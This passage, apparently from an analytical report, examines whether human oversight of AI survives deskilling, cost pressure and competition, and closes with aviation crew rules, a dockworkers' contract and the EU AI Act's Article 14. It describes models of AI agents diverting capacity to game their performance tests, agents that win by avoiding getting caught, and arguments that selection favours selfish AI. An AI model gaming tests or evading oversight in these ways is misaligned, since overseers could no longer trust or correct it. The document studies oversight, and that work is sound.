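There is less evidence on whether skills fade. The best-known study is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which looked at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so differences between patients could explain some of the drop. Salerno and colleagues also cite a study of students who completed tasks better at first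 with coding agents but understood the code less well.

*The Institutional Window* offers a model of how much practice would prevent such a loss. Suppose the AI fails in a share π of cases and the worker properly engages with a share h of them. The worker gains skill φ from each failure they work through and loses γ with each case they wave past. Skill holds steady only if

h ≥ γ / (φπ + γ).

If workers gain ten times as much skill from an AI failure as they lose by approving a case without checking it, then to maintain their skill they must engage with half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, 91% when it fails 1% of the time, and 99% when it fails 0.1% of the time. The paper estimates that doctors in radiology would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the machine, which would defeat the purpose of buying it.

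These alarming figures depend on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures, but a radiologist surely learns something from studying a healthy lung. According to the paper, the problem persists unless checking a correct output teaches as much as checking a failure, but it can become much milder. If a correct output teaches even a tenth as much as a failure, the required share at a 1% failure rate drops from 91% to 48%, and it barely rises as the AI gets better.

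### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. An agent's user has to get a job done and oversee the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the user takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is fine if it passes its tests. Mitchell and her coauthors argue that overseeing an agent also erodes the abilities it requires, because the user does less of the underlying work and loses the skill needed to judge it.

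They also see a possible feedback loop, because developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever has a confident summary, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and oversight will weaken further.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and employers. Developers could have an agent ask users to record their own judgement before it shows its recommendation, or present related changes as a finished batch instead of interrupting at every command. Employers could plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. They could also rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI, and make sure that no reviewer benefits from approving output. Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could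 misuse, and that people may dislike tools that make them think harder.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people won't adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives people results to evaluate while an agent takes actions, and because agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. They agree that better explanations would help but doubt that explanations would be enough, since a worn-out reader doesn't engage with those either. They also argue that making overseers unnecessary through better-aligned AI would require advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

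Their position paper includes no experiment of its own. The short-term part of the claim is well supported, since Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session. The long-term part is more speculative. The colonoscopy doctors may have lost some skill at doing a task, but studies of whether a year of approving an agent's actions makes someone a worse judge of them are hard to find. Most of the remedies also take paid time, which makes each check more expensive while better AI makes it less valuable.

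### When the person makes the result worse

Adding a good overseer often doesn't improve the result, although Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to improve overseers assumes that it would. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower the score when the AI was better.

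Those experiments used AI systems that are now very old, but later medical trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* summarises three randomised trials. In the first, from 2024, giving doctors access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it and took longer, but didn't reliably beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Doctors in both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but again neither group was clearly better than the AI alone.

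A person who approves everything can't cause such losses. Suppose an AI gets 95 cases in 100 right. A rubber stamp leaves the score at 95. A reviewer who corrects two of the five errors but wrongly changes four of the 95 correct answers brings it down to 93. Review improves accuracy only if

p × d > (1 − p) × f,

where d is the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. If d is 40%, a reviewer of an AI with a 5% error rate can afford to spoil about 2% of the correct outputs. When the error rate falls to 1%, that allowance shrinks to 0.4%. Even a conscientious reviewer may eventually do more harm than good, and the firm could then raise quality and save money by removing the checkpoint.

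People seem to overrule good advice. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study with hundreds of radiologists. Those who used an AI tool did about as well on average as those who didn't, though the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight. They also treated it as independent evidence when it often came from the same image they were looking at, so they counted the same information twice.

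The evidence shows people trusting machines both too much and too little. People who click through an agent's requests with no opinion of their own about each command tend to approve too much, while specialists who have already formed a view tend to defer too little.

The medical trials have limits. A doctor who has met the patient may know things that aren't in the file, such as that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse a transfusion. An experiment that gives both sides the same written case leaves out this advantage. Average accuracy also counts every error equally, while a hospital may care most about the few that kill patients.

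### Sending people the doubtful cases

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used an online fact-checking experiment to find the best way to divide work between people and AI. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement, and they put in less effort when the AI looked confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases on which it was confident and send people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing the prediction added almost nothing once people handled only the uncertain cases.

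Sending reviewers only the doubtful cases deals with several problems at once. These cases contain more errors, so each check is more likely to find one and reviewers have more reason to look. Reviewers also get regular practice on hard cases and have fewer chances to spoil right answers. After Vercel made a similar change and stopped requiring review of low-risk code, reviewers raised security concerns far more often on the remaining code.

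Reviewing just the AI's doubtful cases works only if its confidence is a good guide to its errors. Like the Postal Service's clerks, the reviewer never sees the machine's confident mistakes, so a firm would still need to audit a random sample of the confident cases. Knowledge at Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people could learn which tasks to check. Cachon considers knowing when to leave a task to the AI a separate skill from reviewing or correcting its output.

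With agents, the danger of an action may be a better guide to when a person should check it than the AI's confidence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends placing checkpoints before steps that are consequential and hard to reverse, that the agent is very uncertain about, or that affect people other than the user. A confirmation that appears after a payment has gone out can't stop the payment.

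Asking people to approve bigger decisions may also help. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, because a user may want a different feature, but they suggest that people read the plans.

Letting users write the rules in advance looks less promising. In the experiment with 113 people, these rules blocked less overreach than asking users about each action or having another AI review each action.

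It is hard to tell how many firms place their checkpoints well. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers and public documents about agents, chosen for their detail. Forty made clear how the agent used its tools, but only six made clear where a person or rule could stop it.

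## Economic models of whether human checking survives competition

A checker who pays attention and catches faults can still lose the job if much of the benefit goes to people outside the firm. In the break-even example, 1% of items are faulty and the checker catches 80% of the faults. Each missed fault costs the firm $500, so a $3 check saves it $4 on average. But suppose the firm bears only $300 of that loss and its customers bear the other $200. A check then saves the firm $2.40, which is less than the check costs, so the firm stops checking.

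Dropping the check leaves the firm 60 cents per item better off and its customers $1.60 worse off. The firm would keep the check only if it bore at least three-quarters of each loss, or $375. That share rises as the fault rate falls, reaching about 94% at a fault rate of 0.8%. An external cost too small to make the firm drop the check on an old machine can therefore be large enough to make it do so on a better one.

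### When a rival forces others to follow

A firm that cared only about profit would drop this check even if it had no competitors. A monopolist whose managers wanted to protect customers could keep it and accept 60 cents less profit per item. Managers with competitors can do the same only while the price covers their firm's costs, including the check. If competition pushes the price down to the costs of a firm that doesn't check, a firm that keeps the check loses 60 cents on every item and must eventually drop it or close.

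Competition on delivery speed can push a firm to stop checking even if it bears the full $500. Suppose the firm earns $10 per item with checking, which adds a day to delivery. While every firm checks, none loses sales because of the delay. Then a rival stops checking and delivers a day sooner. If one in ten of the careful firm's customers leaves, its profit falls to $9 for each item it used to sell, the same as it would earn by dropping the check and paying for the extra faults. If any more leave, it earns more without the check, even though the check catches as many faults as before.

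Competition can also lead firms to keep human checkers. The table uses the earlier example of a firm that bears $300 of each loss, and assumes that the customer bears the other $200.

| | Firm's cost of checks and faults | Customer's average loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm checks | $3.60 | $0.40 | $4.00 |
| Firm doesn't check | $3.00 | $2.00 | $5.00 |

A customer who knows which firm checks should be willing to pay that firm up to $1.60 more per item, and the firm's extra cost is only 60 cents. If it charges $1 more, it earns 40 cents more per item than its rival, and the customer is still 60 cents better off.

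This doesn't work if customers can't tell which firms check. A firm that only claims to check could then charge the same premium without spending the $3, and customers who realise this will stop paying it. Shipping lines can time how long a terminal keeps their ships, which gives them some leverage over slow ports, but an airline can't see whether anyone checked the bolts behind a panel. It also doesn't work if the $200 falls on a stranger, who has no say in which firm gets the order.

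### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), describe "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but raise productivity very little. These technologies eliminate jobs without creating much demand elsewhere. If a worker does a task for $20, a machine that does it for $19 replaces the worker but saves only $1. A machine that does it for $5 saves $15, and some of that reaches customers as lower prices, which leaves them with money to spend on other people's work.

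Removing a checker can be worse than so-so automation. The firm in the example cuts $3 of paid work to gain 60 cents, and its customers lose more than it gains. The automated ports in McKinsey's survey, which were cheaper to run but slower, may be a real case of so-so automation.

Because this firm gains so little from removing the checker, a charge of 61 cents on each unchecked item would make it bring the checker back.

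### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend this kind of reasoning to a whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.) They expect AI to lower the cost of doing work much faster than anyone can lower the cost of checking it.

Their model numbers all tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. Task i has two costs:

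cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

K combines computing power with recorded knowledge, and S is the stock of human experience. The feedback time, t, is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right. It ranges from milliseconds for a compilation error to years for an investment. Firms automate a task when a machine costs less than the wage, w. A person checks the result only if verifying it costs less than a budget, B.

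Catalini and colleagues define a "safe industrial zone" of tasks that are cheap both to automate and to check, and a "runaway risk zone" of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. They expect firms to automate the tasks in the second zone anyway, without checking them.

Suppose people can afford to check half of all tasks, and that this share is the same no matter how easily a machine can do them. The table shows what happens if K doubles and people then lose a fifth of their experience.

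| | Cheap to automate | Affordable to check | Automated and checked | Automated but unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| K doubles | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Experience then falls by a fifth | 80% | 40% | 32% | 48% |

Better machines increase the amount of checked work at first, but they increase unchecked work just as much. Meta's growing review backlog is broadly consistent with this.

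Catalini and colleagues subtract the second column from the first and call the result the "measurability gap". In this example, it rises from minus 10 percentage points to 30 and then 40. The gap starts out negative even though half of the automated work already goes unchecked, which is a weakness of the measure. They acknowledge that the risk comes from the unchecked work, but still use the gap in their equation for how AI drifts from what people intend.

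### Why the human in the loop may not last

The model treats experience as something that fades unless people keep working. Its yearly change is

time spent doing the work + time spent on simulated practice − d × S,

where d is the rate at which experience fades. In the long run S settles at the sum of the first two terms divided by d. If AI halves the time people spend doing the work and nobody replaces it with practice, experience eventually halves and every check costs twice as much.

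Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop", because junior staff become experts by doing routine work. If d were 10% a year, half of the eventual loss would take about seven years to appear, and the firm would have lower wages in the meantime. A single firm also has little reason to pay for training, since rivals can hire the people it trains.

As evidence, they cite a study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16%, relative to others, in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaced work instead of assisting with it. This shows that fewer young people are getting the experience, but it doesn't yet show that there are fewer good checkers.

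A second problem is the "codifier's curse". When an expert corrects an AI's output, the correction becomes training data for the next version, so the expert helps automate the job. Refusing to take part wouldn't help much, because a firm can usually find another expert who will do it.

Firms can also ask one AI to check another. This costs little and makes much more work look verified. But systems that learned from similar data may share blind spots, and paddo raised the same objection to Claude reviewing Claude. Suppose an AI makes 100 faults. A checker that catches 80% of every kind of fault leaves 20. If the checker shares the AI's blind spots, misses half of the faults for that reason, and catches 80% of the rest, it leaves 60.

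A human checker with a catch rate as low as that of Anthropic's paid testers would still do worse, missing 86 of the 100 faults. So shared blind spots don't by themselves make a person the better choice.

Catalini and colleagues also model how much a firm would choose to spend on checking when it weighs the cost against its liability for harm done by unchecked agents. The firm spends more when it has more agents or bears more of the harm, and less when its agents are better aligned with what people want. This is another form of the break-even rule, and it also implies that better AI leads to less checking.

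Their remedies include tools that help people see what agents are doing, simulated practice, and guarantees from sellers to pay for their agents' mistakes. Guarantees could help when buyers can't see quality, because they give sellers a reason to check the work and buyers can compare them much more easily than they can inspect the work itself.

### What the model assumes and what it proves

| Claim | Where it comes from |
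|---|---|
| Machines eventually do every task more cheaply than people | Follows from the formula i/K if K grows without limit |
| People do less hands-on work as machines improve | Assumption |
| Less hands-on work means less experience | Follows if only hands-on work and simulated practice build experience |
| Less experience makes checks more expensive | Follows if wages and feedback times don't change |
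| AI checkers share the blind spots of the AI they check | Assumption, with no estimate of how much this matters |

The core model also takes the wage, the checking budget and the growth of K as given. So the claim that the gap is "structurally destined to widen" rests on the assumption that K grows faster than people can shorten the feedback time. In some fields people may keep up. For example, Catalini and colleagues point out that people can confirm a mathematical proof without understanding how the AI found it.

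In the equation for experience, people learn nothing from time spent checking. That is hard to believe, given how much paint inspectors and code reviewers learn on the job. If checking builds even some experience, the stock of expertise falls more slowly, at least for people who check carefully.

The formula for the cost of a check is also odd. It multiplies the expert's wage by the feedback time and divides by experience, so the cost of checking a ten-year investment is based on ten years of an expert's pay, even if reading the proposal takes an hour. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the expert remains responsible until the result is known. That fits an auditor who signs a company's accounts better than a colleague who approves a pull request.

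In one of Catalini and colleagues' extensions, experts' pay rises faster with experience than their checking speed does, so a more experienced checker costs more per check. Losing experience would then make checking cheaper, which reverses the result about junior staff. Distinguishing one expert's pay from the supply of experts as a whole could probably reconcile the two results, but the paper leaves the full mathematics of its extensions to a later version.

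The model is most useful for working out what would have to be true for human checking to collapse, but it doesn't show that those conditions hold.

### Can prices keep AI agents on task?

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, looks for something other than human checking that could discipline AI agents. He imagines firms that hand their computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a test of its performance. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on that task. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

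Market prices partly restrain the agents. When they divert capacity, less AI is available for useful work, so firms want fewer people to work alongside it. Wages fall, which makes useful AI work more profitable, and an agent that cares about profit then diverts less.

In one of Pinter's examples, halving the capacity that does useful work cuts output by 13% and makes an extra unit of useful capacity 74% more valuable. If wages couldn't adjust, its value would rise by only 59%. The rest of the increase comes from falling wages, so the restraint comes partly at workers' expense. It disappears if the agent gives no weight to profit.

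Shared risk weakens this discipline. Pinter assumes that a disaster that hits every firm becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity. The disaster would destroy part of the profits but leave the agents' test scores intact. As the risk rises, useful work becomes worth less to an agent relative to gaming the test, so agents divert more capacity, which raises the risk further.

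The feedback can produce more than one stable outcome. In an example where a disaster destroys 99% of output, agents may divert about 3% of capacity or about 87%, depending on how much diversion they expect from each other. The chance of disaster is roughly 14% in the first outcome and 99% in the second. A third outcome, at 35%, is unstable because small changes in expectations would tend to push agents away from it.

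### Can firms check too much?

Pinter then lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for bad code. If there is no shared risk, firms buy too much verification, even though some of the benefit goes to others.

Each owner expects verification to move capacity into useful work at today's wages. But when every firm verifies, they all want more workers and wages rise. Useful work becomes less profitable, so the agents go back to diverting some of the capacity, and each owner gets less than expected from spending on verification. Everyone would be slightly better off if all firms verified a little less.

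When firms share a risk, verification at one firm also makes a disaster less likely for all of them, a benefit that owners don't count. This benefit may or may not outweigh the effect on wages. The external cost in the break-even example is therefore a good reason to suspect that firms across a whole economy check too little, but it doesn't prove that they do.

The case for shifting money from AI capacity to verification is clearer. If all firms shift slightly more than they would choose to on their own, useful output stays almost unchanged, because better control makes up for having less AI. Agents divert less, the shared risk falls, and people are better off. This result comes from the single-industry version of the model. It supports more checking, but not necessarily more human checkers, since software can run a hidden test.

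To gauge the size of these effects, Pinter asked four AI models to assess an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a shared disaster is 0.1% to 1.3%. Shared risk adds at most about 0.13 percentage points to the share of capacity diverted.

These are guesses by AI systems about how often AI systems misbehave, so they deserve little weight. The low diversion was also largely an input to the calculation. The models supplied 36 scenarios as well, two of which imply disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

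### Does competition select for unchecked AI?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, doubts that people will keep control under competitive pressure. In his illustrative story, people check AI output carefully at first. After months or years without needing to correct anything, they remove the checks "in the name of efficiency", and firms and countries that keep them lose out to those that don't.

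Hendrycks argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection, which requires variation, a way to pass on traits, and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because they differ from one another and firms copy the successful ones. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will tend to do better and spread. Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, in the sense that they gain influence at people's expense.

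*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws heavily on this argument and counts it as selfish behaviour when an AI automates a task and leaves many people jobless, even if the AI has no idea what a person is. This definition is broad enough to include Toyoda's loom, so finding "selfish" AI wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar prediction without assuming that AI is selfish. They expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand over control, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". AI can work without rest, and firms can copy it at will. Employing people also brings taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Firms may stop training people for a task as soon as they expect to automate it, which would bring on the shortage of experienced checkers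 before the AI is ready.

Kulveit and colleagues worry more about the political effects. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human workers. The researchers argue that as this dependence fades, firms will use their growing wealth to influence the governments that might have restrained them.

In the earlier example, firms that don't check have a cost advantage of 60 cents per item. To estimate how quickly competition could remove the firms that do check, suppose that the firms that don't check start with half the market and grow faster each year by the same percentage as their cost advantage.

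| Cost of making an item | Cost with a check | Cost without | Advantage | Time to reach 90% of the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $53.60 | $53.00 | 1.1% | Nearly 200 years |
| $1 | $4.60 | $4.00 | 15% | About 16 years |

The growth rule is only an illustration, but it shows why cheap AI could make selection against firms that keep human checks much stronger. Checking is a small part of the price when the work is expensive but most of it when the work costs almost nothing, so a firm that keeps checking would then have to charge much more than rivals that don't. Firms can also copy a rival's decision to drop checks within months, so checking can decline without any firm going bankrupt.

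### Breeding tame machines

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but they compare it to the breeding of domestic animals. Engineers and buyers, unlike evolution in the wild, look ahead and choose the traits they want, which could include obedience. Developers can also redesign a system from scratch or borrow a competitor's ideas, rather than slowly accumulating small mutations. Boudry and Friederich therefore argue that even ruthless competition needn't produce selfish AI, though they agree that AI systems able to reproduce without human supervision would be very dangerous.

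Boudry repeated the case in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). The article also says it is contested whether intelligence brings a drive for power, as some arguments about AI risk assume.

The comparison with breeding is a strong reply to the claim that AI will become selfish, but a weaker one to the claim that firms will stop checking. Selecting for one trait can bring others that breeders didn't think about. Bulldogs were bred for flat faces, and they often struggle to breathe as a result. Similarly, buyers who choose AI agents for speed and price may get agents that work with little supervision, even if nobody wanted supervision to end. Some Claude Code users already turn off permission requests.

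Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. Jedlička argues that people who see a threat also organise against it. They may react before the technology arrives, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Drawing on the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička adds that a technology makes new actions possible, but people decide whether to take them.

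The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that people might not, since economic power can shape both government and public opinion. But Boeing's inspection history supports Jedlička. The machinists' union and the FAA brought back many of the checks the company had removed, though it took three to six years. An AI system might go through several versions in that time, so such opposition may be too slow.

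### Observations that would tell these accounts apart

Under most of these accounts, at least some firms will check less as AI improves, so a fall in checking wouldn't show which account is right. If external costs are the main cause of the fall, firms should bring checks back when they have to bear more of the losses, and should keep more checks where customers can see defect rates. If selection is as strong as both Hendrycks and Kulveit et al. expect, careful firms should lose market share even where customers can see quality. To test this, researchers would need to follow rival firms in one market for several years and record their checks, defects and sales. Meta and Vercel have published how often their unreviewed changes fail, but nobody has shown that skipping review wins customers.

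Testing the argument about junior staff requires measuring their skill. Firms could give work containing the same planted faults to people who learned the job before AI took over the routine work and to people who learned it afterwards, and compare how many faults each group catches at the same number of years into their careers. If the newer group catches just as many, they must be learning from checking or getting enough practice elsewhere.

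Planting faults could also measure, within weeks, how far checkers share blind spots. If two checkers each miss 20% of faults, 4% will get past both when their misses are independent, and close to 20% when they have the same blind spots. Pairing a model with a second copy of itself, then with another company's model, then with a person would measure the overlap in missed faults for each pair, which Catalini and colleagues leave open.

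Pinter suggests estimating how much capacity agents divert to gaming their tests, and how that amount changes with prices and with the way firms reward them. Agents should divert less when useful work becomes more profitable. If they don't, prices won't limit this behavior and firms will depend more heavily on checks.

Jedlička's argument would gain support if firms restored human checkpoints after strikes or public anger even though the cost of checking and their share of the losses had stayed the same. Boeing is an ambiguous example because the regulator's findings and the risk of further accidents also gave the company financial reasons to change.

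## Laws, contracts and liability that keep a person in place

European law requires two pilots on every jet airliner, however good its autopilot is. The regulator has not changed this law so far, and until it does, an airline can't apply the break-even rule to the second pilot.

### The second pilot

Aircraft makers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. This is meant to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, which often carry extra ones so that the crew can take turns resting. Later, one pilot might fly the whole trip.

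In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, based on research for EASA, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) conclude that nobody can currently show the first step towards single-pilot flights, in which one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other rests, to be as safe as keeping two pilots on duty. They drew on industry interviews, a large survey and experiments in two flight simulators, based on solo periods of two and a half hours.

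| Job of the second pilot | What happens while that pilot sleeps |
|---|---|
| Checking decisions | The pilot flying has to check their own. In one simulation, a pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot came back |
| Noticing illness | A colleague takes about 90 seconds on average. Sensors are slower and less accurate, especially when the illness is partial or subtle |
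| Helping in an emergency | The second pilot may be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking |
| Covering short breaks | The pilot flying can't leave the seat, though healthy pilots use the toilet roughly every two hours |

The experiments gave weaker evidence of danger than this list suggests. Crews whose rest ended early handled an engine fire as well as other crews. But few pilots took part, and the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The researchers also couldn't judge how much the systems manufacturers plan to install would help, because manufacturers hadn't described them.

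The study doesn't establish that smaller crews are dangerous, but the rules don't require that proof to keep the pilot. Anyone who wants to remove the pilot has to prove that flying stays as safe. Boeing, by contrast, dropped inspections first and left its union and the FAA to contest the cuts afterwards.

The second pilot's job may also be safe for now because letting one of the two pilots sleep wouldn't save much. Rutten and colleagues expect no economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer shifts, and they found no sign of that. Airlines would also have to pay for new cockpit systems, procedures and training. The big saving would come from flying whole trips with one pilot, which is much further off.

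EASA's plans for smaller crews have become steadily less ambitious. Its rulemaking project was originally called "Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations". In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the project as on hold, under a new title that mentions "smart cockpits" instead of smaller crews. EASA now wants evidence from normal two-pilot flights that the new technology is worthwhile before it considers anything else.

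Pilots' unions take some of the credit for delaying reduced crews. *RCO Update* (2025), from the American pilots' union ALPA, recalls talk of an Airbus A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026 and attributes the delay to "sustained advocacy". The safety findings alone would probably have been enough. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the unions' campaign, and its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* warns that manufacturers, with the support of some airlines, are still proposing reduced crews.

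Strictly, the law requires two pilots rather than effective checking, and it already tolerates short gaps. EASA's guidance allows one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. But to pass the study's performance test for replacing the second pilot, a machine would have to notice a sick pilot as reliably as a colleague does and catch at least as many slips. Few of the firms in earlier sections set themselves such a demanding test before removing a checker.

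*FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FAA withdrew its conditional authorization for single-pilot flights in some Cessna Citation business jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old rules. When a regulator lets people remove a safeguard on certain conditions, it also has to check that they meet those conditions.

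### The dockworkers' contract

On the US East and Gulf Coasts, a union contract keeps people at the cranes. The International Longshoremen's Association struck for three days in October 2024 and won a 62% raise over six years, but it returned to work without resolving the dispute over automation. The two sides settled that dispute in January 2025, just before another strike deadline, according to Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025).

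The resulting agreement, USMX's *Master Contract*, runs until 30 September 2030. USMX is the alliance that bargains for shipping lines and terminal operators.

| Equipment | Terms until 2030 |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and machines, defined as "devoid of human interaction" | Banned |
| Ship-to-shore cranes run from a remote desk | Banned |
| New yard cranes | Remote operation allowed, but a worker must control the container when the crane serves a ship or truck. At least one operator per crane while ships and trucks are both being served |
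| Automated yard cranes already in use | Staffing stays as it was |
| Other new technology that affects jobs | Allowed only after the two sides agree on staffing or an arbitrator decides |

Under the terms in the last row, the union can delay technology but not veto it. An employer must first negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to settle whatever remains, and the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30. Reaching arbitration can therefore take about six months, and the employer cannot buy the equipment until the process ends.

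Before this contract, remote work had let terminals use fewer operators. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, where workers place containers by video and can each handle several cranes. The article, written before the contract was public, reported that employers would add one job for every semi-automated crane, including existing ones. The final text sets the one-operator minimum only for new cranes and leaves existing ones as they were.

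A terminal that breaks the technology rules owes $10,000 a day to a fund that pays benefits to dockworkers. An experienced worker's basic wage rose to $54 an hour in October 2026, so staffing one post around the clock costs about $1,300 a day before overtime and benefits. The fine therefore exceeds the wages saved by cutting up to seven posts, but a terminal that cut 20 would save about $26,000 a day and could afford to pay it. But if the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may stop work, and a closed terminal loses far more than $10,000 a day.

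The contract mostly protects jobs and only incidentally protects the quality of the work. The union can demand that an outsider chosen by both sides audit whether new technology performs as the employer promised. But nobody has to show that an operator prevents accidents or misplaced containers. An appendix claims that people with cameras and sensors can match a machine's precision in gaps of two inches, but it gives no measurements to support this.

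Some of the terms may improve service anyway. Ship cranes seem to work more slowly when operated from a control room, so the ban on remote-controlled cranes might save ships time. The ban on driverless terminals is harder to justify if the fast ones in China are typical of what automation can now do.

American dockworkers have also bargained for money instead of jobs. When shipping containers began to eliminate their work, a 1960 arbitration award made employers pay between 35 cents and a dollar for each ton of cargo packed into containers by people other than dockworkers. Employers still pay these royalties. On the West Coast, where a different union negotiates, driverless trucks and cranes already operate at a terminal in Long Beach. People still operate cranes on the East Coast because of one union's bargaining power, and that union will have to negotiate again in 2030.

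### An observer who doesn't drive

In spring 2025, the American self-driving truck company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said the truck maker PACCAR had asked for this because its vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora didn't think it needed a person there for safety, but it didn't want to refuse a long-standing partner.

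PACCAR, a supplier that Aurora couldn't easily replace, was able to insist on a person in the truck even though Aurora saw no need for one. No crash or regulator forced the change. PACCAR's stated concern was the parts, but its name was on the truck, so an accident could have hurt its reputation even if Aurora's software had caused it.

Urmson also said that the observer wouldn't operate the vehicle and that the software would still do all the driving, including pulling over in an emergency. This is the clearest case of a person being present without having to check the system. An observer may still learn something about how the truck behaves, but the arrangement didn't depend on the observer catching anything.

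Aurora kept observers in its PACCAR trucks as it added routes and began driving at night. It then planned to remove the observers by switching to trucks from another maker, International. In early 2026 it told investors that it would start running those trucks without an observer in the second quarter of that year.

### What Article 14 demands

The most important law on human oversight of AI is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to:

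- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 mostly requires that a person be able to halt the system. It doesn't generally require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect. The exception is software that identifies people from a distance, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a list. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though governments may waive this rule for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

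High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is a list of uses, including hiring, exam grading, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and the control of power and water supplies. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. The second is AI used as a safety component in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices and lifts. A coding agent that changes an ordinary website is in neither group, so Article 14 wouldn't have stopped Vercel from dropping its reviews.

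The rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the date to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission justified the delay by pointing out that the technical standards that firms need in order to comply weren't ready. Until those dates, a firm that removes a person from one of these systems does not breach Article 14, though other laws may still apply.

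The text of Article 14 requires more than a person's presence, since it uses the word "effectively". A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, and doesn't require anyone to measure that share. Anthropic's testers could refuse any command, yet most approved the dangerous one. A firm could train its staff, warn them about automation bias and give them a stop button, and get much the same result.

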